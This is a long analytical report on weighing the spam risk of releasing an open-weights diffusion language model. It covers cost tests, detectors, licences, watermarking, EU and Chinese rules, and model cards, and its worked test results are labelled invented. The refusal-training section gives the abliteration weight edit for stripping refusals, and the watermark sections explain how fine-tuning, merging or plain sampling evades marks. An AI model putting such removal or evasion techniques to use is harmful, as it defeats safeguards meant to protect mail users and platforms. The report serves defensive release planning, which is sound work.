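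A small team shouldn't run a test like this, because it needs a willing institution, data protection approval and very large groups. The researchers would need about 6,700 people per group to reliably tell a click rate of 4 per cent from one of 5 per cent. A small team can instead ask paid volunteers which of two advertisements for the same invented product is more convincing. With 1,500 choices, the margin of error is under three percentage points. This measures persuasion rather than purchases, but it is enough to show whether the new model writes more convincing advertisements than Gemma 4.

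### Willingness to write in bulk

Refusals are the easiest thing to test but the least informative for an open model, because a spammer can retrain the model to remove them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They matter for a hosted model, because its users can't retrain it. Josten and Weis found that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of their rewording requests and that the newer GPT-4o blocked nearly 95 per cent.

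A refusal test is meaningless for a base model, which has only learned to continue text and hasn't been trained to follow or refuse instructions. A refusal rate of zero doesn't show that the developer was careless, and an irrelevant reply to a request for spam isn't a safeguard. The researchers should fine-tune a copy of the model to follow instructions and use that copy in all the other tests.

Testing the release version is still worthwhile because it can reveal refusals that affect honest users. If the model refuses to write 500 product descriptions for a shop, it inconveniences the shop and barely slows down a spammer.

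### A worked example

Suppose the researchers test their diffusion model as planned and get the results below, which are invented. They rent a gaming graphics card for 50 cents an hour and compare their model with Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma and an autoregressive model that also has 3 billion weights. Each row shows the strongest competitor in that test.

| Test | New model | Strongest existing open model |
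|---|---|---|
| Acceptable advertisements per dollar | 70,400 | 163,800 (autoregressive, 3 billion weights) |
| Effective number of messages in 10,000 | 310 | 650 (Gemma 4) |
| Caught by a detector with 1% false alarms | 58% | 93% (Gemma 4) |
| Let through by the spam filter | 29% | 31% (Gemma 4) |
| Preferred by readers in pairs | 36% | 64% (Gemma 4) |
| Bulk requests refused, before and after fine-tuning | 4%, then 0% | 6%, then 0% (Gemma 4) |

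The first row shows why the rival models need to be fine-tuned too. Before fine-tuning, only 30 per cent of the new model's advertisements are usable, because many get the product or the price wrong. Fine-tuning raises the share to 88 per cent. The model writes 40,000 advertisements an hour in large batches, at a cost of 50 cents, so it now produces 70,400 usable ones per dollar. An unaltered Gemma 4 produces 68,400 per dollar and the unaltered small autoregressive model produces 63,000, so the researchers might conclude from this comparison that they built the cheapest spam generator available.

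Then they fine-tune the small autoregressive model on the same examples. The usable share of its output rises from 35 to 91 per cent. Running in batches, it writes 90,000 advertisements an hour, which works out to 163,800 usable ones per dollar. The new model answers a single request four times as fast but produces less than half as much usable text per dollar.

The results for variety, readers' preferences and refusals give no reason to withhold the model. The difference in the filter test is small enough that, with 1,000 messages per model, it could be due to chance.

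Detectability is the exception, because the detector misses 42 per cent of the new model's advertisements but only 7 per cent of Gemma 4's. A large mail provider has other defences, but the small magazine may not be able to afford any filter except a detector.

The researchers train a simple detector on 5,000 of the model's advertisements and 5,000 human ones. At the same false-alarm rate as the original detector, it catches 90 per cent of new advertisements from the model and 81 per cent from a fine-tuned copy whose text was not used in training. The original detector evidently missed them because it had not been prepared for this kind of text.

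They decide to publish the weights, but eight weeks later than planned. In the meantime they publish 20,000 sample texts, including advertisements, submissions and web pages, and send them to the companies that make detectors. If the trained detector had also failed, they would have shared the weights with a few dozen research teams first and looked for a better way to recognise the text.

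## Safeguards for a model that anyone can copy

Before publishing the model's weights, the five researchers could train it to refuse spam, leave spam out of its training data, restrict its use by licence, watermark its text or publish a detector for that text. Anyone who downloads the model can undo or ignore most of these safeguards, often at very little cost. A detector is the most promising safeguard against spam because it runs on the mail provider's computers, where a spammer can't alter it.

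### Refusal training

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually by rewarding it for refusing in further training. This changes the model's weights, so every copy learns to refuse too. But anyone with a copy can remove the refusals with more training, as OpenAI did when testing gpt-oss.

A quicker method, known as abliteration, needs no training at all. Someone runs the model on a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, and records the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *r*, in which those numbers shift when the model is about to refuse. The person then edits each matrix of weights *W* that writes to that part of the network:

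W_new = W − r rᵀ W

Abliteration edits a model's weight matrices so that they can no longer push its activations in the direction of refusal, while leaving most of its other abilities intact. Only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the result. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the West Point military academy, reported a pilot test in which abliterated open models had almost no guardrails against requests related to terrorism. Refusals to write spam are unlikely to survive the editing any better.

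Most requests for spam look innocent, but a model could refuse the few that are obvious, such as a request for 200 five-star reviews by people who never visited the restaurant, or for an email that poses as a particular bank. The spammer could get around the refusal by asking for sample reviews, or by leaving out the bank's name and adding it later.

Refusals also hinder people who fight spam. GPT-4o blocked most of the requests that Josten and Weis made to test spam filters. Companies that train staff to recognise phishing also need convincing examples.

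### Removing training data

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers by removing cyberattack material from the training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model failed twice as often, but its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

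Data removal is harder to undo than refusal training because the model never learned the removed material. An attacker has to find that material and either train the model on it or include it in the model's input. Retraining is also expensive for a model as large as the new Kimi, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts in the 3-trillion-parameter class, about a thousand times the size of the researchers' model.

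Filtering the training data is a suitable safeguard against hacking because much of what an attacker needs is in specialised documents, such as working attack code and accounts of past break-ins. Software can find many of these documents by subject. A model trained without them can still write letters and ordinary programs, although it may be less helpful to people who defend networks.

Spam doesn't depend on specialized knowledge that researchers could remove from the training data. A loan offer to a million strangers can use the same words as one a bank sends its own customers. If the researchers deleted every spam email from their training data, the model would still learn to advertise from shop websites, magazines and honest newsletters. Developers already filter a lot of junk out of their web data to improve quality, and their models can still write spam. To prevent that, the researchers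 would have to remove all persuasive writing, which would make the model useless to an honest shop.

A spammer could also replace the missing examples easily. Five thousand advertisements of 200 tokens each come to only a million tokens, and a small model can train on them within hours. Mail providers would have to train it on similar examples to turn it into a spam filter.

### Licences with use restrictions

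A licence lets people use a model on certain conditions, and the developer can sue someone who breaks them. The conditions can extend to altered copies, and most spam would break a licence like BLOOM's. But the developer has to notice the breach and find out who is responsible, and a spam email doesn't show the sender's real name or which model wrote it.

Licences work better against companies that can be identified and have a reputation to protect. The licence for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Certain businesses that rent out the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above a set number of users or amount of revenue must carry its branding. These conditions mainly protect Moonshot's commercial interests. A developer could use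 a similar clause to require hosting companies to close spammers' accounts, but spammers could avoid it by running the model themselves.

Licence restrictions burden honest users, who may need legal advice to find out what a vague term such as "harmful text" covers. Some would instead choose a model with a more permissive licence, such as gpt-oss.

### Publishing a detector with the model

A developer can train a detector on the model's output and publish it with the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Spammers can make the detector less accurate by fine-tuning the model.

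Spammers can also download the detector and check their messages before sending them. If it catches 90 per cent of generated messages, a spammer has to generate about ten to get one that passes. At the earlier estimate of $10 per million messages generated in batches, a million that pass would cost about $100, plus the cost of running the detector. That is a substantial increase for a spammer who wants new text for every recipient. If each text goes to a thousand people, generation costs only about 10 cents per million messages sent.

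Faster sampling makes this kind of evasion cheaper if the speed carries over to large batches. A spammer could reduce the cost further by fine-tuning the model on the messages that passed, so that more of its output gets through.

The researchers could avoid this problem by giving the detector only to mail providers and other organisations that filter text, or by publishing sample texts so these organisations can train their own. To test a private filter, a spammer has to send messages and see which ones arrive. This is slower and may expose the campaign. The small magazine from the earlier example probably couldn't train a detector and would have to rely on a company that sells one.

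#### Detecting the purpose of a text

A detector for machine-written text will flag an honest AI-written newsletter as readily as spam. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether AI models can find advertisements disguised as ordinary posts. Its dataset contains 4,992 posts from the Chinese social network Rednote, including 612 disguised advertisements.

GPT-4o did best among the models not specially trained for the task. It caught 84 per cent of the hidden advertisements, but more than half of the posts it flagged were not advertisements. In a sample of 1,000 posts with 123 hidden advertisements, it would find about 103 of them and wrongly flag about 119 other posts.

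Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on their collection. Its F1 score, which combines the share of advertisements found with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 42.1 to 75.6 per cent, compared with 59.7 for GPT-4o. The model is still too inaccurate to delete posts automatically, but a platform could use one like it to select posts for a person to check. The result may not carry over to email, because the posts came with pictures and comments that also contained clues.

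### How a watermark works

A detector checks for patterns typical of a model's text, which can resemble those in some human writing. A watermark is a pattern that the developer adds on purpose, so it can be much easier to distinguish from chance.

In one common watermarking method, the software uses a secret key and one or more preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest. The division looks random and changes from one position to the next. Before choosing a token, the software multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent.

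In the example from the first section, a model continues "The shop opens at" with "nine" 40 per cent of the time and "ten" 25 per cent. Suppose "ten" is green, "nine" is not, other green tokens make up half of the remaining 35 per cent, and the factor is 7.4. The probability of "ten" then rises to 50 per cent and that of "nine" falls to 11 per cent.

Two words can each make a fluent sentence even if only one makes it true. If the request says that the shop opens at nine, the model might give "nine" a probability of 99 per cent, and the watermark would lower that to about 96 per cent. The watermark's pattern is therefore strongest where the model can choose among several words. It is weak where only one wording is correct, though it can still cause occasional mistakes there.

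Developers can choose a smaller watermarking factor to protect text quality, but this makes the pattern fainter. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse, after Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its model Claude.

#### The detection statistic

Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses this formula:

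z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The result, *z*, is how many standard deviations the green count is above the count expected by chance. The paper sets the threshold at 4.

If half of the vocabulary is green, a human email of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. An email with 140 green tokens has a *z* of 40 ÷ 7.1, or 5.7, which is above the threshold of 4, so it counts as watermarked. A human text exceeds that threshold by chance about once in 30,000 cases. The test would wrongly flag about 30 of every million human messages, compared with 50,000 for a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of them.

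The table shows how the result depends on length when 70 per cent of the tokens are green.

| Tokens in the text | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 25 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 70 | 50 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 140 | 100 | 5.7 |
| 400 | 280 | 200 | 8.0 |

A single 50-token message falls below the threshold, but spammers send many messages. If a mail provider can tell that 20 differently worded messages belong to one campaign, it can count their tokens together. The total is then 700 green tokens out of 1,000, which gives a *z* of 12.6. Identical copies of one message would add no evidence.

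Rewording the text with another model weakens the pattern because it replaces some green tokens and changes the lists for the tokens that follow. *Watermarking* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand a determined attacker. Their attacker makes small changes one at a time, keeping only those that don't reduce the quality, until the text no longer has the pattern.

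### Why a user of open weights can leave it out

The watermark comes from the sampling software, not from the weights, so a spammer who downloads the weights can avoid it by using ordinary sampling software, which doesn't add one. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) therefore describes watermarks of this kind as inapplicable to open models. In *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a small comparison of watermarking methods needed little more than an open model, public tools and a configuration flag, which a spammer would leave off.

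Honest users have less reason than spammers to avoid the watermark, so it could end up mainly on honest text. Suppose a model writes 900 honest messages and 100 spam messages, and half of the honest messages but only 5 per cent of the spam carry the watermark. Spam would then make up 5 of the 455 watermarked messages, or about 1 per cent, and 95 of the 545 others, or about 17 per cent. A filter that treated the watermark as a sign of spam would mostly catch honest messages.

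### Building the watermark into the weights

Researchers have tried to build the watermark into the model itself, so that it appears whichever software the user chooses. In one approach, distillation, the developer trains the model to imitate watermarked text until the model favours green tokens on its own. In another, the developer uses a secret key to make slight changes to some of the weights, which shifts the output in a way the key holder can detect.

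*Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (2023) used the gap between a model's full-precision weights and their compressed form to plant a watermark, but further training easily removed it. In 2024 Christ and colleagues proved that a watermark in the weights could be impossible to remove, but only under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested how well such watermarks survive the changes that users commonly make.

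| Change to the model | Effect on the watermark |
|---|---|
| Compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits | It survives, with no visible difference between the two |
| Pruning, which sets less important weights to zero | It survives |
| Merging with another model | Watermarks made by editing the weights last better than others |
| Fine-tuning | It disappears |

Compression and pruning leave the watermark in place because they are meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning is meant to change that behaviour, and in the paper, fine-tuning a model on one task removed the watermark from its answers on that task. This makes the watermark a weak safeguard against spam, because a spammer would fine-tune the model on advertisements and then use it to write more of them.

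*OpenStamp* (2026), which introduces a newer watermarking method, notes that after a model is trained to follow instructions, its watermark may stay strong in general text but weaken in its answers to requests. A developer who tested only general text could easily think the watermark was still working.

*OpenStamp* tests its watermark against an attacker who trains the model on up to 60 million tokens of OpenWebText, the collection that the Brown students built for their copy of GPT-2. That is 60 times as much text as 5,000 short advertisements. The tests measure how much watermarked text the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of human text. At that rate, a mail provider would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human messages, so a watermark could do well in these tests and still be too weak for filtering email.

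#### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and requires no training. If a spammer averages a watermarked model equally with an unmarked copy, the weight changes that carry the watermark shrink by half.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* introduces a form of distillation that prepares a model's watermark during training for merging with other models. The paper tests it on merges with several fine-tuned models, on repeated merges and with three ways of combining the weights. Merging with the unmarked original was a good approximation of the worst case, so developers who rely on such a watermark should avoid publishing an unmarked version of the same model.

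Developers who watermark a model's output have to decide who gets the key. Mail providers need it to detect the watermark, but a spammer who obtains it can check which messages evade detection, as with a published detector.

### Watermarks for diffusion models

The usual watermarking method uses the preceding tokens to decide which tokens are "green" and get a boost, but a diffusion model may not have chosen those preceding tokens yet. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) solves this by averaging over the tokens that might appear there. Suppose the preceding word has a 60 per cent chance of being "shop" and a 40 per cent chance of being "store", and "opens" is green only after "shop". In simplified terms, the software gives "opens" 60 per cent of the usual boost. It also slightly favours "shop", because that makes a green token more likely in the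 next position.

The watermark detector is the same as for autoregressive models. Gloaguen and colleagues report that it caught more than 99 per cent of watermarked texts, and that the watermark caused minimal loss of quality and resisted editing about as well as existing watermarks.

*Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* describes a method that avoids the problem by choosing the green list according to a token's position in the text. Its detector tries several versions of the lists and reports a watermark if any of them passes the threshold, so each extra version adds to the risk of a false alarm. With ten versions, that risk could rise from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

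*Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says that researchers are only beginning to explore watermarks for diffusion language models, and it mentions earlier work on models that fill in blanks. DiffusionGemma instead replaces random tokens and may change a word several times, so its developers would need to test a watermark separately. The methods described here also work during sampling, so someone with the weights can leave them out.

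### The European duty to mark text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Those systems must now comply too, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

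The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish between a complete AI system and a component such as a model. An open-source system must comply with Article 50. An open-source model that doesn't amount to a system is exempt, though the Commission encourages its developer to build in marking where this is feasible and proportionate. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

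Applied to the researchers' model, the guidelines suggest the following:

| Activity in the EU | Duty to mark the output |
|---|---|
| Publishing only the weights | No |
| Offering a public chat page that uses the model | Yes |
| Selling a newsletter-writing tool built on the model | Yes |
| Using the model only to correct grammar or translate | No |
| Building a private program around the model to write spam | Probably, but hard to enforce |
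| Delivering other people's messages | No |

Many spammers seem to use language models mainly to improve their English, and the exemption for grammar and translation could let them do this without anyone having to mark the text. The Act also exempts systems used solely for scientific research, but the researchers couldn't rely on that exemption if they offered a chat page to the general public.

Under a separate rule, people and organisations that use AI professionally must tell readers when AI has written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This would cover a network of machine-written political news sites, but not an advertisement for sunglasses.

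A company that violates Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies and start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €500,000 could be fined up to €15,000.

#### The code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out one voluntary way to comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content*. By September 2026 it had roughly 190 signatories.

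Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) summarises the final version. Signatories must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens but may leave shorter text unmarked, which would exempt much spam. They must also offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge, and make their watermark detectors work with those of other companies by 2 February 2027.

The first draft of the EU code of practice suggested that open models should carry watermarks in their weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. In April 2026 the human rights organisation WITNESS urged the drafters to keep such a measure in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026). The final code softened the requirements for model-level marking. Fine-tuning easily removes these watermarks, so a strict requirement would have burdened honest developers without stopping many spammers. But under the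 softer version, companies that build on an open model may have to add the marking themselves.

Companies may not find a good way to mark text. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) observes that robust methods remain limited, and that cost alone doesn't excuse a company from the duty. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code lists watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable methods. The guidelines require only what is technically feasible, not the use of experimental research. A company that offers a diffusion model might therefore argue that watermarks for such models aren't ready, but it would still have to consider other methods, such as keeping a log of the output.

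There is also no agreed way to test whether a mark works. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that companies will initially have to rely on their own tests. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 doesn't require a shared test or an independent audit. A company could therefore report a high detection rate on long, unedited texts, which would be little evidence that the mark can be detected in short advertisements from a fine-tuned copy.

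### China's labelling rules

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online AI services to add visible labels and to put information about a file's origin in its metadata. For text, the visible label can be a short notice at the beginning or end. A service may omit the visible label from text if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a record.

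The Chinese rules also require platforms that distribute content to check files for the hidden information and add a warning to content that is, or appears to be, AI-generated. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and the rules forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously. The EU's guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve existing marks.

These duties fall on services, platforms and users, and publishing model weights does not in itself count as providing an online AI service. Someone who runs an open model at home and posts its output still has to declare that the text is AI-generated, but a spammer is unlikely to do so. Copying plain text out of a file also leaves the metadata behind, so a platform would have to recognise the text by other means.

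### Choosing safeguards for a model that can write spam

| Safeguard | After copying | After retraining | Cost to honest users | Effect on spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains | Easily removed | Refusals of legitimate marketing and security work | Very small |
| Removing training data | Remains | A few thousand examples can restore the ability | Worse at advertising and at recognising spam | Very small |
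| Licence | Still applies | Still applies | Legal advice and uncertainty | Small, mainly through hosting companies |
| Public detector | Works | Less accurate | False alarms, and flags on honest AI text | Moderate until spammers test against it |
| Private detector or published samples | Works | Less accurate, but defenders can update it | The same | Probably the largest |
| Watermark added during sampling | Users can leave it out | Users can leave it out | Small loss of quality, and identifiable text | Almost none with open weights |
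| Watermark in the weights | Remains | Fine-tuning can remove it | The same, with no easy way to opt out | Small, mainly against unskilled spammers |

The table's effects on spam are judgements, because nobody seems to have compared these safeguards on real campaigns. They suggest that the researchers should spend most of their effort on sample texts, including some from fine-tuned copies, and on helping mail providers and detector companies use them. The instruction-following version can refuse openly fraudulent requests, as long as the researchers check that it still writes ordinary advertisements. If they offer a public chat page in the EU, they should give it a sampling watermark, because they control its software and Article 50 requires them to mark the text.

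A watermark in the weights would be worth adding if, after the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 advertisements, the watermark could still be detected in new advertisements it generated, at a false-alarm rate that a mail provider could accept. The researchers could test this in a day or two with the advertisements they already have.

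## Writing down the decision and watching what follows

The five researchers now have to explain their decision in writing. They can do so in the paper on their method and in a model card, a page published with the weights that covers how the developer made and tested the model, what it is for and where it fails. The papers and the model card compared below all mention misuse, but none gives a figure for spam.

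### What NeurIPS asks authors

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every submission to include a statement on the work's broader impact. The next year it introduced a checklist that drew on model cards and other sources (NeurIPS, 2021).

The 2026 NeurIPS template includes a checklist, in which authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. The conference rejects papers that omit the checklist and publishes the final answers with each accepted paper. It generally doesn't reject papers for answering "No" or "N/A". ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language technology conferences, has a similar checklist and doesn't reject papers for such answers either.

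The question on broader impacts asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Under the guidance, researchers should point out any direct path to a harmful use. For example, researchers who improve the quality of a generative model can reasonably mention that people might use it to make deepfakes for disinformation, but those who develop a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks don't need to mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

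A faster way of sampling text falls between these examples. Like the optimising algorithm, it speeds up something people already do and has many harmless uses. But an optimising algorithm is several steps away from any particular harm, because someone still has to choose the data, train a model and misuse it. A faster text sampler could directly reduce a spammer's costs if the speedup holds for large batches. A paper presenting one should therefore include a sentence about spam.

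The guidance also suggests ways to reduce harm, such as gated release and monitoring for misuse. One suggestion, "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML", could increase the risk of spam by making text generators easier for spammers to use.

The question on safeguards concerns data and models with a high risk of misuse, like pre-trained language models. It covers measures the authors have already taken, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risk.

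### How four diffusion papers answered

In *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model Jointly With the Latent Space*, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) introduce a model that cleans up a numerical representation of a text and turns it into words only at the end. They warn that better text and lower sampling costs could make it easier to produce misleading, low-quality or "spam-like text at scale", and that a responsible release should consider misuse tests and suitable safeguards.

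Their model was 2 to 13 times as fast as the other diffusion models they tested, but they didn't compare it with an autoregressive model. With 1,024 refinement steps, it took 40 seconds to generate 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each in one batch, or about 410 tokens per second on one data-centre processor. The earlier estimate for Gemma 4, running large batches on a newer processor, was around 14,000 tokens per second. Using fewer steps is faster but can spoil the text. In one 128-step sample, a news story about a restaurant repeats "of the second" dozens of times.

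Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization*, also name spam as a risk, along with misinformation and impersonation. They answer "N/A" on safeguards, but in their justification they promise that any weights they release will be for research use and come with usage notes. Usage notes are a safeguard, if a weak one, so the answer and the justification don't match. They also point out that they aren't offering a service to users, but that provides little protection if the weights are released.

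Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) answer "Yes" to the question on broader impacts in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*. Their one-sentence justification describes harms such as disinformation as "inherited from text generation broadly" and not qualitatively new at this scale. It mentions no positive effects, although the question asks for both positive and negative ones. They answer "N/A" on safeguards, reasoning that their model adds no capabilities or risks beyond those of existing small open models.

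Their results partly support that claim about marginal risk. On a standard collection of web text, their best model has a perplexity of about 22.1, compared with 17.5 for an ordinary autoregressive model trained on the same text (lower is better). They estimate that their method needs about 20 times as much training computation to match an autoregressive model. Neither figure measures the cost of generating usable text.

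Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*, trained small models to imitate larger ones. They warn that better small models make it cheaper to produce text in bulk, which can help spammers. They answer "Yes" to the question about safeguards and refer to an appendix, but the appendix only lists possible measures, such as watermarks and access controls, and doesn't say that they applied any. They consider safety tests necessary before anyone deploys these models in open-ended products for users. Publishing the weights isn't deployment in that sense, so they could release the models without running the tests.

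| Paper | Mentions spam | Safeguards | Release plans | Misuse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meshchaninov and colleagues | Yes | Recommended, none described | Code | None reported |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | "N/A", but promises usage notes | Code, and possibly weights | None reported |
| Yang and colleagues | No, only disinformation | "N/A" | Code and weights after acceptance | None reported |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | "Yes", but lists only possible measures | Code, weights and data | None reported |

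The release plans are all promises, except that Meshchaninov and colleagues say their code is already public. A reader would have to check each project's download page to see whether the weights are available.

### DiffusionGemma's model card

Google's Hugging Face model card for DiffusionGemma lists marketing copy and email drafts among the intended uses. Spammers want the same kinds of text, so the card could easily have discussed bulk misuse.

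Google's safety tests covered five named categories: sexual abuse of children, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The list may not be complete, but it doesn't include spam, phishing, fake reviews or other fraud. Google ran the tests without safety filters, which is sensible because people can run the model without them. The model card describes the safety results only in words, as "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but it gives 15 benchmark scores for the model's abilities and compares each with Gemma 4's.

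The card has only a few lines on misuse. It warns that models of this kind can generate false, misleading or harmful text and refers readers to Google's toolkit for responsible use. It encourages developers to add safeguards that suit their products. It relies on technical limitations, education and a way for users to report abuse to counter malicious use. Education helps people who might misuse a model by accident, but spammers do so deliberately.

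Google released DiffusionGemma under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, alter, sell and redistribute the model if they keep the required notices. The licence has no list of forbidden uses, so sending spam generated with DiffusionGemma doesn't violate it, even if it breaks the law. A stricter licence would probably have stopped few spammers.

To judge the spam risk, a reader would need to know how many usable messages per dollar the model generates in large batches, and how that compares with Gemma 4. The card gives the speed only for small batches. It also doesn't report how well existing detectors recognise the model's output, or how the model behaves after fine-tuning on advertisements.

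### Whether such statements are empty

Critics can fairly object that most of these statements could never turn out to be false. "This model could facilitate spam" is true of every text generator, so readers learn nothing from it about a particular model, and authors can copy it from one paper to the next. The checklist gives them little reason to be more specific, because a vague "Yes" is easy to write and an "N/A" rarely counts against a paper.

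In fairness, the models in these papers are mostly tiny, and the added risk is probably small. Sun and colleagues' two models have 10.5 million and 93 million weights, fewer than the smallest GPT-2. Much of the text in these papers is also unprompted, so a spammer would have to train the models further to write about a particular product. One sample from Wu and colleagues contains the nonsensical line "I realized I needed to wake up at 20am". A long misuse report on such a model would be a waste of time, and NeurIPS asks for only one or two sentences.

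This is a good defence of short statements, but it doesn't explain the lack of figures. Yang and colleagues' answer is among the shortest and arguably the most useful, because someone could check it. It would be wrong if their model wrote usable advertisements more cheaply than existing small models. They could have checked this in a few days with a cost test like the five researchers'. Such a test would need trivial computing compared with the roughly 7,700 processor-hours Meshchaninov and colleagues used to train their main model.

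A weak demonstration model is also poor evidence of what its method can do at a larger scale. Wu and colleagues mention companion work that applies their method to a model with 8 billion weights. If someone releases that model, it needs its own record.

The defence is much weaker for DiffusionGemma, which writes usable text on request and has a large audience. Its added risk may still be small, for the reasons given in the cost estimates, but Google could have shown this in a paragraph.

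### A record in one paragraph

One paragraph is also enough for the five researchers. The example below uses the invented results from their tests, with cost converted to dollars per million messages.

> **Spam assessment.** This diffusion model has 3 billion weights, and its most likely misuse is bulk advertising and junk web pages. Running in large batches on a rented gaming card, a fine-tuned copy wrote usable advertisements for about $14 per million. A fine-tuned autoregressive model of the same size did so for about $6. Readers preferred Gemma 4's advertisements to this model's in 64 per cent of pairs. A standard spam filter let through 29 per cent of this model's messages and 31 per cent of Gemma 4's. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an existing detector caught only 58 per cent of this model's advertisements and 93 per cent of Gemma 4's. A detector trained on this model's output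 caught 90 per cent of its advertisements and 81 per cent of a fine-tuned copy's. The team therefore published 20,000 sample texts eight weeks before the weights. It tested only English and did not measure any effect on the volume of spam. It expects little additional email spam but is less sure about junk web pages and unprotected submission forms. It will repeat the cost test if new software doubles the model's throughput, and will review reports of abuse after three and six months.

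The researchers can put this paragraph in the model card and the paper. They can then answer "Yes" to both checklist questions and cite the paragraph, because the sample texts are a safeguard they already have in place. Including the existing detector's poor result also makes the paragraph more credible.

The promise to repeat the cost test matters because a model can be made to generate text faster without any change to its published weights. Wu and colleagues tried several sampling procedures on the same model. One took 80 steps to score 0.724 on a measure of similarity to human writing, about the same as the 0.722 another scored in 1,024 steps. If an outsider found a similar shortcut for the researchers' model, the $14 figure would be out of date.

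### What the developer can watch

Downloads are the easiest thing to count. In late August 2026, the DiffusionGemma page on Hugging Face showed 1,952,156 downloads in the previous month. The number of users could be much lower, since a company that fetches the files every day on 100 test machines would add about 3,000 downloads a month. A spammer needs only one copy and can get it elsewhere. A download count therefore reflects interest in a model and how widely copies have spread, but it is almost useless for measuring misuse.

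**Derived models** are more informative. People who upload an altered version often name the original, so the researchers can search for copies with the refusals removed or with extra training on marketing text. Most of the marketing versions will probably have honest uses, but the researchers can still run their output through the detector and add it to the published samples. The search won't find versions that a spammer keeps private.

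A lack of abuse reports is weak evidence that nobody is misusing the model, because people who receive spam usually can't tell which model wrote it. Mail providers and hosting companies can send better reports because they see whole campaigns. The researchers should give these companies a named contact and ask them for the full text of the messages to test.

**Detector hits** come closest to measuring use by spammers. Suppose a mail provider runs the researchers' detector on 100,000 spam messages from before the release and it flags 1,000, all of them false alarms. Six months later it flags 1,400 out of another 100,000. If the detector catches 81 per cent of the text from fine-tuned copies, the correction for detector errors gives:

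(1.4 − 1.0) ÷ (81 − 1.0) = 0.5 per cent

The model would then have written about 500 of the 100,000 messages. The provider needs large samples to estimate this, because with 1,000 messages in each, the same increase would be from 10 flagged messages to 14, which could easily be chance. Another new model with a similar style could also raise the count. The share alone also doesn't show whether the total volume of spam has grown.

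### What the developer can still change

The researchers can't recall the weights, but they can still respond to what they find.

| Response after release | Effect on copies already in use |
|---|---|
| Remove the weights from the download page | None, though new users have to look elsewhere |
| Adopt a stricter licence | None if the first licence is irrevocable, as Apache 2.0 is |
| Correct the model card | None, but users and mail providers get better information |
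| Publish new samples or retrain the detector | Their output becomes easier to recognise |
| Report spammers to hosting companies | The companies can close those accounts |
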